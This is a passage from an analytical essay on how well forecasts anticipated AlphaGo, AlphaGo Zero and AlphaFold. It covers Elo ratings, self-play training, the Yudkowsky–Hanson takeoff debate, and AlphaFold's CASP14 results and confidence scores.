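Treating the professionals' estimate as an independent chance in each game also judges them harshly. If their 5 or 10% was the chance that AlphaGo had overtaken Lee since October, the result was a one-in-twenty or one-in-ten event, which good forecasters regularly see. The prediction sites did better, giving AlphaGo a 64 or 65% chance of winning the match, which corresponds to about 58% per game and a 24% chance of a 4–1 score.

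Five games are too few to measure AlphaGo's strength precisely. With four wins in five, the 95% confidence interval for its chance of winning a game runs from 28% to 99.5%, which puts its rating between 160 points below Lee's and about 920 above. That is enough to reject the professionals' 10%, and just enough to reject the self-play chart. Lee said afterwards that AlphaGo was "still at a level that can be challenged by humans", Janjevic (2016) reported in *AlphaGo wins final match in duel against Lee*. GoRatings, a list that ranks professional players, kept AlphaGo behind Ke Jie until July, when it moved AlphaGo into first place, according to The Jakarta Post's *AlphaGo now world's No 1 Go player* (2016).

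The independence assumption is a bigger problem than sampling error. AlphaGo's loss had a specific cause, whereas the rating calculation assumes that losses are random and equally likely in every game. An opponent who knew how to reproduce that loss might have won far more often than one game in five.

### AlphaGo Master and Ke Jie

Around the new year of 2017 a later version, AlphaGo Master, played 60 online games against top professionals and won them all. Sixty wins are much better evidence of strength than five games. A player with less than a 95% chance of winning each game would have less than a 5% chance of winning all 60, so Master was probably at least 500 Elo points stronger than its opponents as a group.

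In May 2017 AlphaGo met Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, in Wuzhen, China, and won all three games. Ke lost the first by only half a point, but this was weak evidence that the game was close, because AlphaGo picked moves to maximize its chance of winning, regardless of the margin, and often gave up points when it was ahead.

At the same event Silver disclosed the team's comparison of AlphaGo's versions, according to Andy Okun, who reported from Wuzhen for American Go players. Master could give three handicap stones to the version that beat Lee, which could give three to the version that beat Fan Hui. Master also used a tenth of the computing power of the Lee version. Silver warned that handicaps between programs don't necessarily translate into handicaps against people. Some professionals thought this might be partly because a program with a three-stone lead plays slackly and lets its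 opponent catch up.

The published ratings are reason for the same caution. On the 2017 scale, the Lee version is about 600 points above the Fan version and Master is about 1,100 above the Lee version, though both gaps were three handicap stones. Stones are worth more to stronger players, which may explain part of the difference. But matches against humans helped set the ratings at both ends of the first gap, while the second gap came from games between programs, so self-play may have inflated it again.

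### AlphaGo Zero: learning without human games

According to Brundage, Hassabis said at a conference in February 2016 that DeepMind intended to try training AlphaGo by self-play alone. Earlier Go programs that learned this way had reached only a weak amateur level, and research suggested that training might oscillate or a program might forget what it had learned. Myungwan Kim had argued before the Lee match that a program that played mostly against itself would stop improving.

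DeepMind had some evidence of its own. The value network in the version that beat Lee had learned from fast games that the full program, including its search, played against itself, rather than from games between policy networks alone. The team had repeated that cycle several times. Silver and colleagues later called this process a first step towards AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games.

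AlphaGo Zero started from random play. It had the rules, the positions of the stones, the recent history of the game and the fact that a Go board looks the same when turned or reflected. One neural network did the work of both the policy network and the value network, and the program no longer played positions out to the end with a crude policy. Training repeated a cycle:

1. The program plays games against itself, using a search of 1,600 simulations for each move. For every position it records π, the share of the visits that each move received, and afterwards z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not.
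2. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities p get closer to π and its estimate of the result v gets closer to z.
3. The new network plays 400 games against the best one so far, and replaces it if it wins more than 55% of them.

The quantity that training reduces is

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong estimates of who will win. The second, summed over all moves, penalises move probabilities that differ from the share of visits the search gave each move. The third keeps the network's parameters θ small so that it does not just memorise games. The cycle works because the search usually finds better moves than the network alone. If the network gives a move a 1% chance and the search spends 30% of its visits on it, training moves that probability towards 30%. The next search uses the updated probabilities and looks further ahead.

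After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that beat Lee, which had trained for several months. Silver and colleagues called this surprising. After three days it beat that version 100–0 under the time limits of the Seoul match, running on one machine with 4 of Google's neural-network chips, while the older version used 48. A larger network that trained for 40 days beat Master 89–11. Its Elo rating was 5,185 and Master's was 4,858, a gap at which the Elo formula predicts that the stronger player will score 87%. The researchers also trained an identical network on human games. It was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught player was beating it within a day.

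The word "surprisingly" is the closest thing in print to a record of what the team had expected. It appeared after the result, and there seems to be no earlier public forecast to check it against. It is still reasonable evidence that the speed exceeded the developers' expectations, since they had an interest in seeming to know what they were doing. They used the word once more, to describe a shortfall. Human beginners learn early about ladders, which are capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them much later in its training than more sophisticated ideas.

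### What became of the delusions

The paper on AlphaGo Zero does not mention delusions, but several features of the training bear on them.

First, AlphaGo Zero used search results as the training target for its policy network. The original AlphaGo's policy network could keep giving a strong move a probability of one in ten thousand, however often the search found the move useful. In AlphaGo Zero, each such discovery raised the move's prior probability, so the next version examined it sooner.

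The network can learn from the search that a move is good only if the search tries it, so the team also added noise. At the position where the program was about to move, each move's prior became 75% the network's probability and 25% a random number, drawn so that a few moves got most of the random share. By a rough calculation, a move with almost no probability from the network gets a prior above 1% in about one position in fifty. With the constant in the 2016 formula and 1,600 visits, that raises its bonus from 0.02 to 2 or more, and the search will certainly try it. Over millions of games, the search therefore tries many moves it would otherwise neglect.

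Another risk was that the program would misjudge a position as lost, resign, and never learn that it could have won. The team switched resignation off in 10% of the self-play games and set the resignation threshold so that fewer than 5% of the resigned games were ones AlphaGo could have won.

None of this protects against a mistake that both sides make, because self-play games keep confirming it. The test each new network had to pass has the same limit, because its opponent was the previous version. Even the 100–0 result came against a related program. There is good evidence that delusions had become rarer, but only weak evidence that they had gone. Outsiders later found a trick that beats strong Go programs trained in this way.

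The method carried over to other games. In December 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaZero, a more general version that taught itself Go, chess and shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. The best chess programs were already superhuman, but *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes them as tuned so closely to chess that adapting them to another problem took great human effort. According to *Truth from Zero* (2017), AlphaZero played Stockfish, one of the best of these programs, and won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. Counting each draw as half a win, AlphaZero scored 64%, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points.

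*Truth from Zero* described the Go result as the greater achievement because AlphaGo Zero's rating was more than 1,500 points above the best humans. Taken literally, a 1,500-point gap means the best human would win about one game in 5,600. But AlphaGo Zero's rating was not measured directly against humans. It came from games against Master, whose rating depends on games against the Lee version, the only one of the three that had played a human in the rated games.

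### Should outsiders have been surprised?

Hassabis and many others have described AlphaGo's victory as coming a decade before experts expected. On the eve of the match, Brundage argued that the surprise was partly the experts' own fault. In 2011 the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend of computer Go and predicted superhuman play in four years, about one year too early. In early 2015 Michael Bowling, who led the research that solved a form of poker, had told Brundage that it would take five years at most. Rival programs were also improving quickly by adding neural networks, and Facebook's had gained two or three amateur ranks in a few months. Brundage therefore thought claims of a ten-year wait rested on "cherry-picked and unscientific expert polls".

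His own examples are open to the same complaint. Yamashita made a proper forecast, years ahead and from data, but Bowling's is a remark that Brundage reported after the Fan Hui match. Brundage also conceded that progress had slowed after 2011, so the same extrapolation in 2014 would probably have given a later date.

Brundage's argument about computing power was stronger. DeepMind's 2016 paper had tested AlphaGo on different amounts of hardware. With one graphics processor it was rated around 2,200, only slightly above the best commercial programs. On the largest cluster, with 280 graphics processors and 1,920 ordinary processors, it was rated well over 3,000. Hardware alone took the same program from amateur to professional strength. No rival had a comparable cluster, or a team of 15 to 20 people. Brundage extended the hardware trend from two seconds of thinking per move to about five minutes,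 which is seven doublings, and estimated a rating of about 3,500, level with Lee. He also considered the improvements DeepMind must have made since October and Hassabis's evident confidence, and concluded that AlphaGo had "a very good chance" of winning. He warned that returns to hardware might diminish. He made the forecast before the match, from public information, and it was right about the result.

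AlphaGo Zero played far better than the Lee version on a twelfth as many chips. Silver and colleagues traced much of the gain to two changes in network design, each worth roughly 600 Elo points. They used a deeper type of network borrowed from image recognition, and they merged the policy and value networks. Computing power still mattered, but mainly in training. If a self-play game lasts about 200 moves at 0.4 seconds each, a single machine would need about 12 years to play the 4.9 million games of the three-day run, so DeepMind must have used something like 1,500 machines at once. Few others could have done that in 2017, so an outsider would have needed to know DeepMind's budget as well as its ideas to forecast AlphaGo Zero.

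*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technological progress, measures a jump by how many years of progress, at the earlier rate, arrive at once. It treats ten years as the threshold for a substantial discontinuity. The group found none that large in computer chess between 1984 and 2018. Go is not among its finished cases, but the same method gives a rough estimate for AlphaGo. Go programs had been gaining about one amateur rank a year, and one rank is worth about one handicap stone. By Silver's account, the Fan version was four stones ahead of the best earlier programs, the Lee version seven and Master ten. Allowing for the time that passed, this puts AlphaGo about four years ahead of the trend in October 2015, between six and seven in March 2016, and just under nine at the start of 2017. That is a large jump, but it falls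 short of the group's threshold. If progress had recently slowed, as Brundage said, the true figures are higher. Silver's caveat about handicap stones applies to all these estimates.

The dates also depend on the measure used. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, AI Impacts, 2020) puts superhuman play at 2017 and finds that programs took over 30 years to get there from a human beginner's level. Katja Grace did not count the wins over Ke Jie as sufficient proof. She reasoned that because AlphaGo Zero beat Master in 89 of 100 games, it would beat Ke more than half the time if Master would beat him more than 11% of the time. The arithmetic is correct, since the odds come out even at 11%, but the step from Master to Ke relies again on the Elo assumption that strength against one opponent carries over to another.

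Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), drew a much larger conclusion. In 2008 he had debated with the economist Robin Hanson whether one AI project could suddenly outstrip the rest of the world, a scenario nicknamed "foom". Yudkowsky thought it could, while Hanson expected many firms to advance together, borrowing from one another.

In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky listed what he took to be evidence for his side. He argued that AlphaGo Zero had quickly passed everything people had learned about Go, so human skill was no natural barrier. A single laboratory had also pulled far ahead, although the opposing view implied that a good program should need many components from many companies. He added that the program was simple, and that if nobody else could build it, that was because Google had special chips or because DeepMind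 knew better than others how to use existing ideas. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes his later remark that AlphaGo contained very little innovation relative to earlier AI technology, "and yet it broke trends on Go performance".

Replying in *How Different AGI Software*, Hanson accepted that a small team can keep its work secret and sometimes make a big advance. He called such innovations lumpy, meaning some bring far more gain for the effort than others. But he argued that big lumps are rare and that most of the value in an industry comes from many small ones, which people find through detailed practice. He also held that one simple program's success at one thing is little evidence of how complex a broadly capable system would have to be.

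They disagree partly about how much Go shows about other fields. Yudkowsky is right that the strength of Go programs jumped while the underlying technology advanced in small steps. Of the two design changes worth 600 points each, for example, one was a published technique from another field. Anyone who forecast Go by extending the trend of past programs would have missed the jump, and the same could happen elsewhere. Hanson is right that Go is unusual. It had almost no market, its programmers worked in small groups, and Google then spent far more on it than anyone had before. A jump in effort explains much of the jump in results, and such a jump is less likely where many rich companies already compete. DeepMind's lead was also temporary. After it published its method, Wu and his volunteers built KataGo, which anyone can download. But DeepMind's decision to publish was the decisive step, and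 a company that kept its method secret might have stayed ahead for longer.

Yudkowsky also expected too much of AlphaGo. After its second win, he wrote a post arguing that superhuman play might look like an even game to human observers and still end in a win for the machine. When the post was republished, he added a note at the top saying that the way AlphaGo lost game four had at least partly invalidated it (Yudkowsky, 2016, *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*). Game five fit his argument, since it looked even to the commentators and AlphaGo won. His argument held for most of AlphaGo's play but did not allow for delusions.

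Neither side could say whether progress also jumped inside DeepMind, a question raised on the Issawiki page. The published ratings climbed fairly steadily, from 3,144 in October 2015 to 3,739 in March 2016, 4,858 by January 2017 and 5,185 later that year, and AlphaGo Zero's strength rose smoothly during training. People who saw every internal version had much less reason for surprise than people who saw only these four. But DeepMind chose which versions to report. It would be more useful to know how many other designs the team tried before the first AlphaGo and how good the second-best of them was, but DeepMind does not seem to have published those figures.

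## 2018 to 2020: AlphaFold from CASP13 to CASP14

On 13 March 2016, the day AlphaGo lost its only game to Lee Sedol, a film crew recorded Hassabis and Silver walking through Seoul. According to *Know when to fold ’em* (Kahn, 2020), Hassabis told Silver he was "sure" that DeepMind could now solve protein folding. Because this was filmed, we don't have to rely on his memory of what he expected. But he gave no date or score, so no later result could have proved him wrong.

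DeepMind's first idea was to treat protein folding the way it had treated Go. Durrani reported in Chemistry World that a few researchers spent an internal week of free projects training a program by trial and error to play Foldit, an online game in which volunteers fold proteins. The approach didn't carry over because AlphaGo had improved by playing against itself, and protein folding has no opponent. The team, which grew from about six people to 20, instead trained networks on structures from the Protein Data Bank, which held about 170,000 by 2020.

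### The first AlphaFold

The network's main evidence about a protein's shape came from evolution. Related proteins in different species have similar sequences and nearly the same shape. If two residues touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often survives only if the other changes to fit, so across thousands of relatives the two positions tend to change together. Biologists look for such pairs in a multiple sequence alignment, a table in which each row is a related protein and each column is a position in the chain.

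Earlier programs used the alignment to predict which residues were in contact, usually meaning less than 8 ångströms apart. AlphaFold predicted the probability that the distance between each pair of residues fell within each of many ranges, and a second network predicted angles. The program then turned the probabilities into an energy, which was low for shapes that fit the likely distances, and adjusted the chain step by step until the energy stopped falling. DeepMind had tried more complicated ways of building the chain but found halfway through the contest that the simple one worked as well, according to *AlphaFold @ CASP13*.

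At CASP13, in 2018, AlphaFold had the highest score on 25 of the 43 hardest proteins, compared with three for the next best group. AlQuraishi estimated the advance at about 1.8 times the average gain of recent rounds. John Moult, the biologist who co-founded CASP, later told Durrani that it was a surprise, "but not one that blew your socks off", because other groups had come close on many proteins. Kahn reports that AlphaFold was still fairly inaccurate almost half the time and matched X-ray crystallography, the standard laboratory method, on only about three of 104 proteins.

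After this result AlQuraishi published his forecast of a mean score of about 85 by 2022, but he worried that people had gone home from the conference too optimistic. He argued that the field would gain only once from DeepMind's bringing in its engineering, and that laboratories were not publishing new structures any faster, so nobody would get better predictions by waiting for more data. He also guessed that about half of AlphaFold's gain came from simple ideas that academic groups could copy quickly. They did copy them, and by 2020 other groups had overtaken the first AlphaFold and some had put their improved methods on public servers.

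His argument was reasonable, but data turned out to matter less than he thought. He later found that the second AlphaFold could beat the first after training on only 1% of the structures, Durrani writes. John Jumper, the physicist who took over the project after CASP13, told Durrani that designing the network around proteins had therefore been worth about 100 times as much data.

Jumper did not treat the win as success. "It's not our goal to be good in a relative sense", he told Williams (2020), in *Inside DeepMind’s four-year mission to solve one of biology’s greatest challenges*. Internally, the team called its goal "biological relevance", meaning that seeing a prediction would help biologists do better experiments. A contest score cannot confirm or refute that the team has met this demanding aim, because a drug designer needs more accuracy than someone who only wants to know which family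 a protein belongs to.

### How AlphaFold 2 predicts a structure

The team started again instead of improving the first program. AlphaFold 2 is one large network that takes in a protein's sequence and gives out the position of every atom. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *AlphaFold 2*, the slides they showed at the CASP14 conference, set out its parts in roughly this order:

1. The program searches public databases for related sequences and builds the alignment. It also looks for up to four known structures of similar proteins, called templates.
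2. It sets up a second table with an entry for every pair of residues, which holds what the network has worked out so far about how the two relate. A protein of 300 residues has 90,000 entries.
3. A part of the network called the Evoformer passes information back and forth between the two tables many times.
4. The structure module turns the result into positions in space.
5. The network runs again with its own output as an extra input, and repeats this several times. The team calls this recycling.
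6. A conventional physics program nudges apart any atoms that overlap. This usually changes the structure very little.

The third step relies on attention, a method that the team borrowed from language models. For each residue, the network calculates how much information to take from every other residue. Apart from a scaling constant, the weight that residue i puts on residue j within one sequence is

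a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j + b_ij) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m + b_im)

The network computes a list of numbers q_i from residue i and another, k_j, from residue j. During training, it learns to make their product large when information about j is useful for updating i. The term b_ij comes from the table of pairs. The weights for residue i add up to 1, and the network updates i with the weighted average of information from the other residues.

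If there are ten residues with equal products, and the table of pairs gives one of them b = 2 and the rest b = 0, that residue gets e² / (e² + 9), or 45% of the weight, and each of the others gets about 6%. So if the table suggests that two residues are close, the network gives that pair more weight when it processes the sequences. In the other direction, when two columns of the alignment change together, the network updates the table's entry for that pair. The first AlphaFold used a type of network developed for image recognition, which passed information mostly between neighbouring cells of a table, while attention can connect any two residues in one step.

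The table of pairs also has to be geometrically consistent. If residue A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 6 from C, then A and C can be at most 11 apart. The Evoformer updates the entry for each pair using the entries for the other two sides of such triangles, so confident estimates for two pairs constrain the third.

The structure module treats every residue as a separate rigid piece that can move and turn. Nothing holds neighbouring residues together at this stage, so the network has to learn that they form a chain. The calculation gives the same shape however the protein is turned in space, so the network doesn't have to learn each orientation separately. The first AlphaFold predicted distances that could contradict one another, but this can't happen here because the module's output is a three-dimensional structure. Training can also compare that structure with the experimental one and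 use the error to adjust every part of the network, including the part that reads the alignment.

The last output, pLDDT, estimates the network's own error by predicting another score, lDDT (local distance difference test), which assessors can calculate only when they have the true structure. To find a residue's lDDT for alpha carbons, they take the true distances from its alpha carbon to all others within 15 ångströms. They calculate the percentages of these distances that the prediction reproduces to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms, then average the four percentages. If a residue has 40 such neighbours, and the prediction gets 20 distances right to within 0.5 ångströms, 30 to within 1, 38 to within 2 and all 40 to within 4, its lDDT is (50 + 75 + 95 + 100) / 4, or 80.

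During training, the network predicts this score for each residue, and its prediction is corrected against the real value. AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning, which it learned from self-play, had no such check. A network can still be overconfident about proteins unlike those it trained on, so CASP14 tested pLDDT as well as the predicted structures.

lDDT differs from GDT_TS in one way that mattered later. It compares only nearby distances and never lays one whole structure over another. If a program predicts both halves of a protein correctly but sets them at the wrong angle, lDDT stays high and GDT_TS falls.

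### What the team knew before the contest

DeepMind planned its work in six-month cycles. Jumper told Williams that the first half of each cycle usually brought no improvement and "some despair". Then something would work, and the scores would rise and level off again. The worst stretch came soon after CASP13, when for three months nothing beat the 2018 results and the team began to panic. Hassabis told Kahn that the Go project and a later one on the video game StarCraft had followed the same pattern.

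Progress of this kind is hard to extrapolate, even for people who see every measurement. Someone extrapolating from a flat quarter would have predicted no improvement, while someone extrapolating from a good one would have predicted near-perfect structures within months. Using several whole cycles might have given a better forecast. DeepMind does not seem to have published the scores or any projection based on them.

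On 21 November 2019 Kathryn Tunyasuvunakool, who prepared the team's test proteins, opened the results for about 50 structures that laboratories had recently added to the Protein Data Bank. Many of the predictions were within 1.5 ångströms. She told Kahn that she had felt scared because she assumed she had let proteins from the training data into the test. She and others searched the training data for several days and found no such mistake. Jumper told Williams that the results that autumn were "quite scarily good" and that the team checked everything it could think of, trying to make the improvement go away.

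Both accounts date from the weeks around the CASP14 announcement, a year after the event, so hindsight may have exaggerated them. But two members of the team separately said that they had spent days looking for an error in the good result, which they would hardly have done if they had expected it. AlphaFold's accuracy in late 2019 was almost certainly higher than its developers had expected.

An error of 1.5 ångströms corresponds to a GDT_TS of about 90. In the contest, half of AlphaFold's predictions had an error below 1.6 ångströms, measured on alpha carbons. The team had therefore seen results close to the final level about six months before the contest began, and a year before the public did. But the test was limited evidence of how AlphaFold would do in the contest. Bouatta and colleagues point out that a random recent structure from the archive is on average easier to predict than most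 CASP proteins, and Kahn says only that "many" predictions were this good, without giving a median.

### The dispute over a coronavirus protein

The team's next evidence came during the COVID-19 pandemic. On 4 March 2020, after some hesitation, DeepMind released predicted structures for several little-studied proteins of the virus, SARS-CoV-2. In April a computational biologist wrote that one model was probably the best they had seen for that protein, but that it was wrong in three ways. A 2006 paper indicated that four copies of the protein join together, and the model allowed for only two.

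The team took the objection seriously and spent about a month trying, without success, to get AlphaFold to produce a structure that fit it. "It was a low point", Jumper told Williams. The old experiments turned out to be sound, but researchers had misread them, and almost everything the team had concluded from its model was right. Jumper said this convinced the team that its system was good, and better than any other that had produced a public prediction for the protein.

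Williams does not name the protein, but it was probably ORF3a, the one protein in the March release whose structure a laboratory soon determined. Synced (2020) reports that a Berkeley group released the structure on 17 June, and Fortune (2020) reports that Tunyasuvunakool recognised the predicted shape as soon as she saw it. If the protein was ORF3a, the team became confident midway through the contest, which ran from May to August.

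This is better evidence than the November 2019 test in one respect. DeepMind published the prediction, with a date, before anyone had the answer, so neither a leak nor a careless test set could explain its success. But DeepMind could learn much less from one correct prediction among several than from the 92 scored predictions in the contest.

Some of the team's confidence reached the public before the CASP14 results. In *Computational predictions of protein structures associated with COVID-19*, updated on 4 August 2020, Jumper, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues wrote that a comparison with experiment strengthened their "original hope" of drawing biologically relevant conclusions from blind predictions of very difficult proteins. The wording is cautious for people who had seen the previous nine months' results.

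Nobody at DeepMind appears to have published a numerical forecast for CASP14 before the contest, such as a target score, a predicted median or a probability of reaching 90. The recorded expectations are Hassabis's remark in Seoul, the aim of biological relevance and the hope expressed in August. As with the Lee match, the developers described their internal measurements publicly only after the result was known.

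### The CASP14 results

CASP announced the results on 30 November 2020. AlphaFold's median GDT_TS was 92.4. On the hardest proteins, those with no detectable resemblance to any known structure, its median was 87. The CASP assessors rank groups by how far their predictions score above the average, and on that measure AlphaFold scored 244.0 and the next group 90.8.

The counts differ a little between sources. *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that 58 of 92 assessed protein parts (63%) scored above 90 and 87 scored above 70. The organisers counted about two thirds of 96 above 90. AlQuraishi reported that AlphaFold was best on 88 of 97 targets, while Kryshtafovych and colleagues found only four on which another group scored higher. Groups could submit five predictions for each protein, so counts based on first choices can differ from counts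 based on the best of the five.

AlphaFold entered in the category for human teams, and people intervened on a few proteins. Their help mattered on three of these, raising the average score by 1.14 points, from about 86.9 to 88.0. By the end of the contest, the team had improved the automatic system so much that manual work added only 0.01 points.

Like Tunyasuvunakool a year earlier, Moult first suspected a mistake, or that somebody had published some of the structures, or that DeepMind had got hold of unpublished data. So he asked Andrei Lupas, a biologist in Tübingen and one of the CASP judges, to set a special test. Lupas's group had worked for about ten years on a protein from the membrane of an ancient type of microbe. They had X-ray data but could not work out the structure from it, so DeepMind could not have seen the answer. With AlphaFold's prediction as a starting point, the structure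 "just fell out within half an hour", Lupas told Kahn.

That test rules out cheating for one protein. For the rest, the evidence is indirect but strong. AlQuraishi noted that other groups had done badly on the same proteins, which would be hard to explain if the proteins had been easy or similar to public structures. DeepMind later tested AlphaFold on a large sample of structures that laboratories had deposited after its training data ended, and *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* reports high accuracy on these as well. DeepMind ran this last test itself, but anyone could repeat it after the company released the program.

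### How the forecasts did

AlQuraishi is the only person who left several forecasts that one can compare with the result.

| AlQuraishi's expectation | When he stated it | Result in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean GDT_TS of about 85 by 2022, if the trend continued | Published in 2018 | Mean of 88.0 over all proteins |
| Median error of 4 ångströms by 2022 | Recalled in 2020 | 1.6 ångströms |
| Most proteins above 90 only in the late 2020s | Recalled in 2020 | About two thirds above 90 |
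| Median of about 80, on hearing that DeepMind would call the problem solved | Recalled within weeks | Median of 92.4 |

The published forecast was more accurate than his own later account suggests. He forecast a mean score, and he seems to have drawn the trend from the hardest category. For the most difficult proteins, the organisers' trend line of the best 2020 predictions ends at about 85. His number was nearly right, and the result came two years earlier than he forecast. But he had meant only the broad path of the chain, and the 2020 predictions often had the side chains right as well.

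The last row of the table is the most informative, because he formed that expectation days before he learned the result, when he already knew that DeepMind would declare the problem solved. He was still 12 points too low. By the organisers' conversion, a score of 80 corresponds to an error of about 2.5 ångströms. He wrote in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* that he might once have said that nobody could reach an error of 1.6 ångströms without simulating the physics.

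CASP's organisers had shared his belief. In 2008 they introduced a category for refining predictions, on the assumption that methods that learn from data would reach a limit and that only physics could supply the last bit of accuracy. Kryshtafovych and colleagues concluded that this assumption seems to have been wrong. No refinement of any other group's prediction came near the accuracy of AlphaFold's unrefined predictions.

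Other outsiders' statements are harder to assess. DeepMind (2020) quoted Venki Ramakrishnan, a Nobel laureate and then president of the Royal Society, as saying that the advance had come decades before many people in the field would have predicted, but he named no such predictions. AlQuraishi had forecast the late 2020s, so by his estimate the result came seven to nine years early. He may have been more optimistic than most, but nobody has produced a written forecast that the result would come decades after 2020.

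AlphaFold's lead is shorter when measured by the other groups' rate of progress. On proteins of medium difficulty, their best predictions averaged 75 in 2020, ten points higher than two years before. AlphaFold's overall median was 17 points above that, equal to between three and four years of progress at that rate. This probably underestimates the lead, since points are harder to gain near the top of the scale. By either estimate, the lead is less than the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a substantial discontinuity.

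Whether the result was a "solution" depends on how the problem is defined. CASP's announcement, *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research* (2020), quotes Kryshtafovych as saying that the problem was "largely solved for single proteins". AlQuraishi agreed, but noted that AlphaFold did not predict complexes of several proteins, needed related sequences, and revealed nothing about how a chain folds over time. He argued that most of the remaining gaps, including complexes, were now engineering problems, because people knew that a solution existed. Users began to test this forecast once they had the program.

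### Why a few predictions scored badly

Five of AlphaFold's predictions scored below 70. AlQuraishi had feared that a high median might hide many bad results, and was struck by how few there were. He traced two of the five to proteins whose structures were determined by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), a method that works on proteins in solution, and the other three to proteins that are part of a larger complex.

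In the NMR cases, the experiment was at least partly responsible. NMR measures which atoms are close together, and researchers then look for shapes that fit. For one protein, T1029, AlphaFold's prediction fit those measurements better than the structure the laboratory had submitted. Another group reanalysed the data and got a structure that matched the prediction with a GDT_TS of 89. The group used AlphaFold's model in the reanalysis, so this match is not independent confirmation and is weaker evidence than the better fit to the original measurements. The other protein, T1027, moves between several shapes, and AlphaFold may have predicted one of the rarer ones.

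Among the complexes, AlphaFold did worst on a piece of a bacterial flagellum, the tail a bacterium swims with. More than 50 copies of the piece interlock, and part of each copy fills a space in its neighbour. AlphaFold predicted a long flat section correctly but curled it and set it at the wrong angle, and scored about 50. The organisers had given contestants the sequence of one copy and no details of the assembly. They did not count the result as a computational failure, although they accepted that the predicted shape was a poorer picture of the protein in a living cell.

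Even when a prediction scores high, some of its difference from the experimental structure may come from the experiment. In a crystal, protein molecules press against one another and bend. An assessor looked at 105 residues in seven proteins where the best predictions disagreed with the crystal structure and refinement had not helped. Sixty-four of those residues were close to a point where neighbouring molecules touched.

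This kind of explanation needs some care, because a developer could excuse any bad prediction by blaming the experiment or the missing context. Here the organisers and outside groups made most of the arguments, and for T1029 they could point to raw data. The case is weaker for the flagellum, because the prediction was still wrong even though the error can be explained.

With other proteins, AlphaFold had the information it needed, but its design was at fault. An enzyme of 2,180 residues, from a virus that infects bacteria, exposed a fault that the team had not known about. The organisers released it both whole and as nine pieces. AlphaFold needs about 30 related sequences for a good prediction, and for several pieces the search found too few. The team found more by searching with the whole sequence, but when they ran the whole chain through the network, parts of it came out unfolded. Jumper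 and colleagues called this long-chain collapse. They had trained the network on stretches of 256 residues, and it did not work properly on a chain more than eight times as long.

They worked around it by predicting the pieces separately, with the larger alignment, and feeding the results back to the network as templates for the whole chain. The average score of the pieces rose from 67.4 to 85.4. Then they trained the network further on stretches of 384 residues, and the improved version reached 86.5 with no manual work. The system had done worse than its developers expected, and they found and fixed the problem within the contest's three-week deadlines and the months that followed.

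Some proteins hold a zinc atom, and others take their shape only when three copies join. The program received one chain, with no information about zinc or partners, and the team had not asked it to account for them, yet it predicted shapes that left room for them. The team's slides show one example of each, with scores of 98.2 and 85.9, and attribute this to the network implicitly modelling the missing context. It had presumably learned to do so from training structures that included the zinc or the partners. Nothing in the slides indicates that anyone had expected it.

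### How well pLDDT flagged errors

The team used pLDDT throughout the contest to decide which predictions needed attention. The enzyme's nine pieces are a good test of pLDDT because Jumper and colleagues published the confidence and score of the automatic system's first attempt at each.

| Piece | pLDDT | GDT_TS |
|---|---|---|
| T1037 | 83.9 | 82.9 |
| T1041 | 83.7 | 86.6 |
| T1035 | 81.7 | 92.6 |
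| T1031 | 80.6 | 87.6 |
| T1042 | 79.7 | 62.1 |
| T1039 | 75.0 | 79.2 |
| T1040 | 73.1 | 55.0 |
| T1033 | 54.7 | 44.0 |
| T1043 | 37.5 | 16.6 |

The two columns measure different things, so only the order is comparable. The three pieces with the lowest confidence were also the three worst predictions, and the rank correlation over all nine is 0.83. But T1042 and T1031 had almost the same confidence, and their scores differed by 25 points. The team could use pLDDT to identify very poor predictions, but it was much less useful for telling good predictions from mediocre ones.

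The coronavirus protein ORF8 shows both the value of pLDDT and a danger in using it. The first search found only 19 related sequences, and the network's low confidence alerted the team to a problem. They added sequences from other databases, trained an experimental version that gives several different predictions, ran it repeatedly, and submitted the most confident results. The best-ranked prediction scored 87. But someone who tries enough variants and keeps the most confident one may select for overconfidence instead of accuracy. Jumper and colleagues warned of this, and before submitting they checked on five other viral proteins that higher confidence went with higher accuracy. The same was true across all their attempts at ORF8.

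On its slides, the AlphaFold team gave a median error of 3.3 points between the predicted and the true lDDT of whole chains, and concluded that AlphaFold "knows when it is wrong". The median excludes the pieces of the long enzyme and one other protein. The team may have had good reason to leave the pieces out, since it predicted them as parts of one chain, but they include the automatic system's worst predictions. A median is also little affected by rare large errors, the ones users most need to be warned about. AlQuraishi was more cautious, and thought that AlphaFold might be able to warn users about its few bad predictions but that nobody knew yet.

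pLDDT could not reveal the failure on T1024, a protein that pumps drugs out of a bacterial cell. The protein opens alternately towards the inside and the outside of the cell, and nobody could tell from the sequence which position the laboratory had captured. AlphaFold's first five predictions were nearly identical. Confidence was low only in the section that links the protein's two halves, which suggested that the halves might move, but did not show that the network had predicted a different position from the one in the experiment. lDDT would have been high even with the halves wrongly positioned relative to each other, because each half was correct on its own.

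A researcher noticed the problem when the network's predicted distances included contacts that were missing from its final structure. The team then gave the network templates in the outward-facing position, but these had no effect until the team cut the number of related sequences from 5,702 to 30. The team submitted five predictions that covered both positions, and the third was closer to the experimental structure than any other group's prediction. The best score for the whole protein rose from 60.8 to 79.3. Contestants did not know that the crystal had contained another molecule, which held the pump open towards the outside. A later study, based on measured distances within the protein, suggests that AlphaFold's first-ranked prediction accurately showed the inward-facing position, whose structure no laboratory had yet solved.

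## 2021 to 2026: what users found AlphaFold could and could not do

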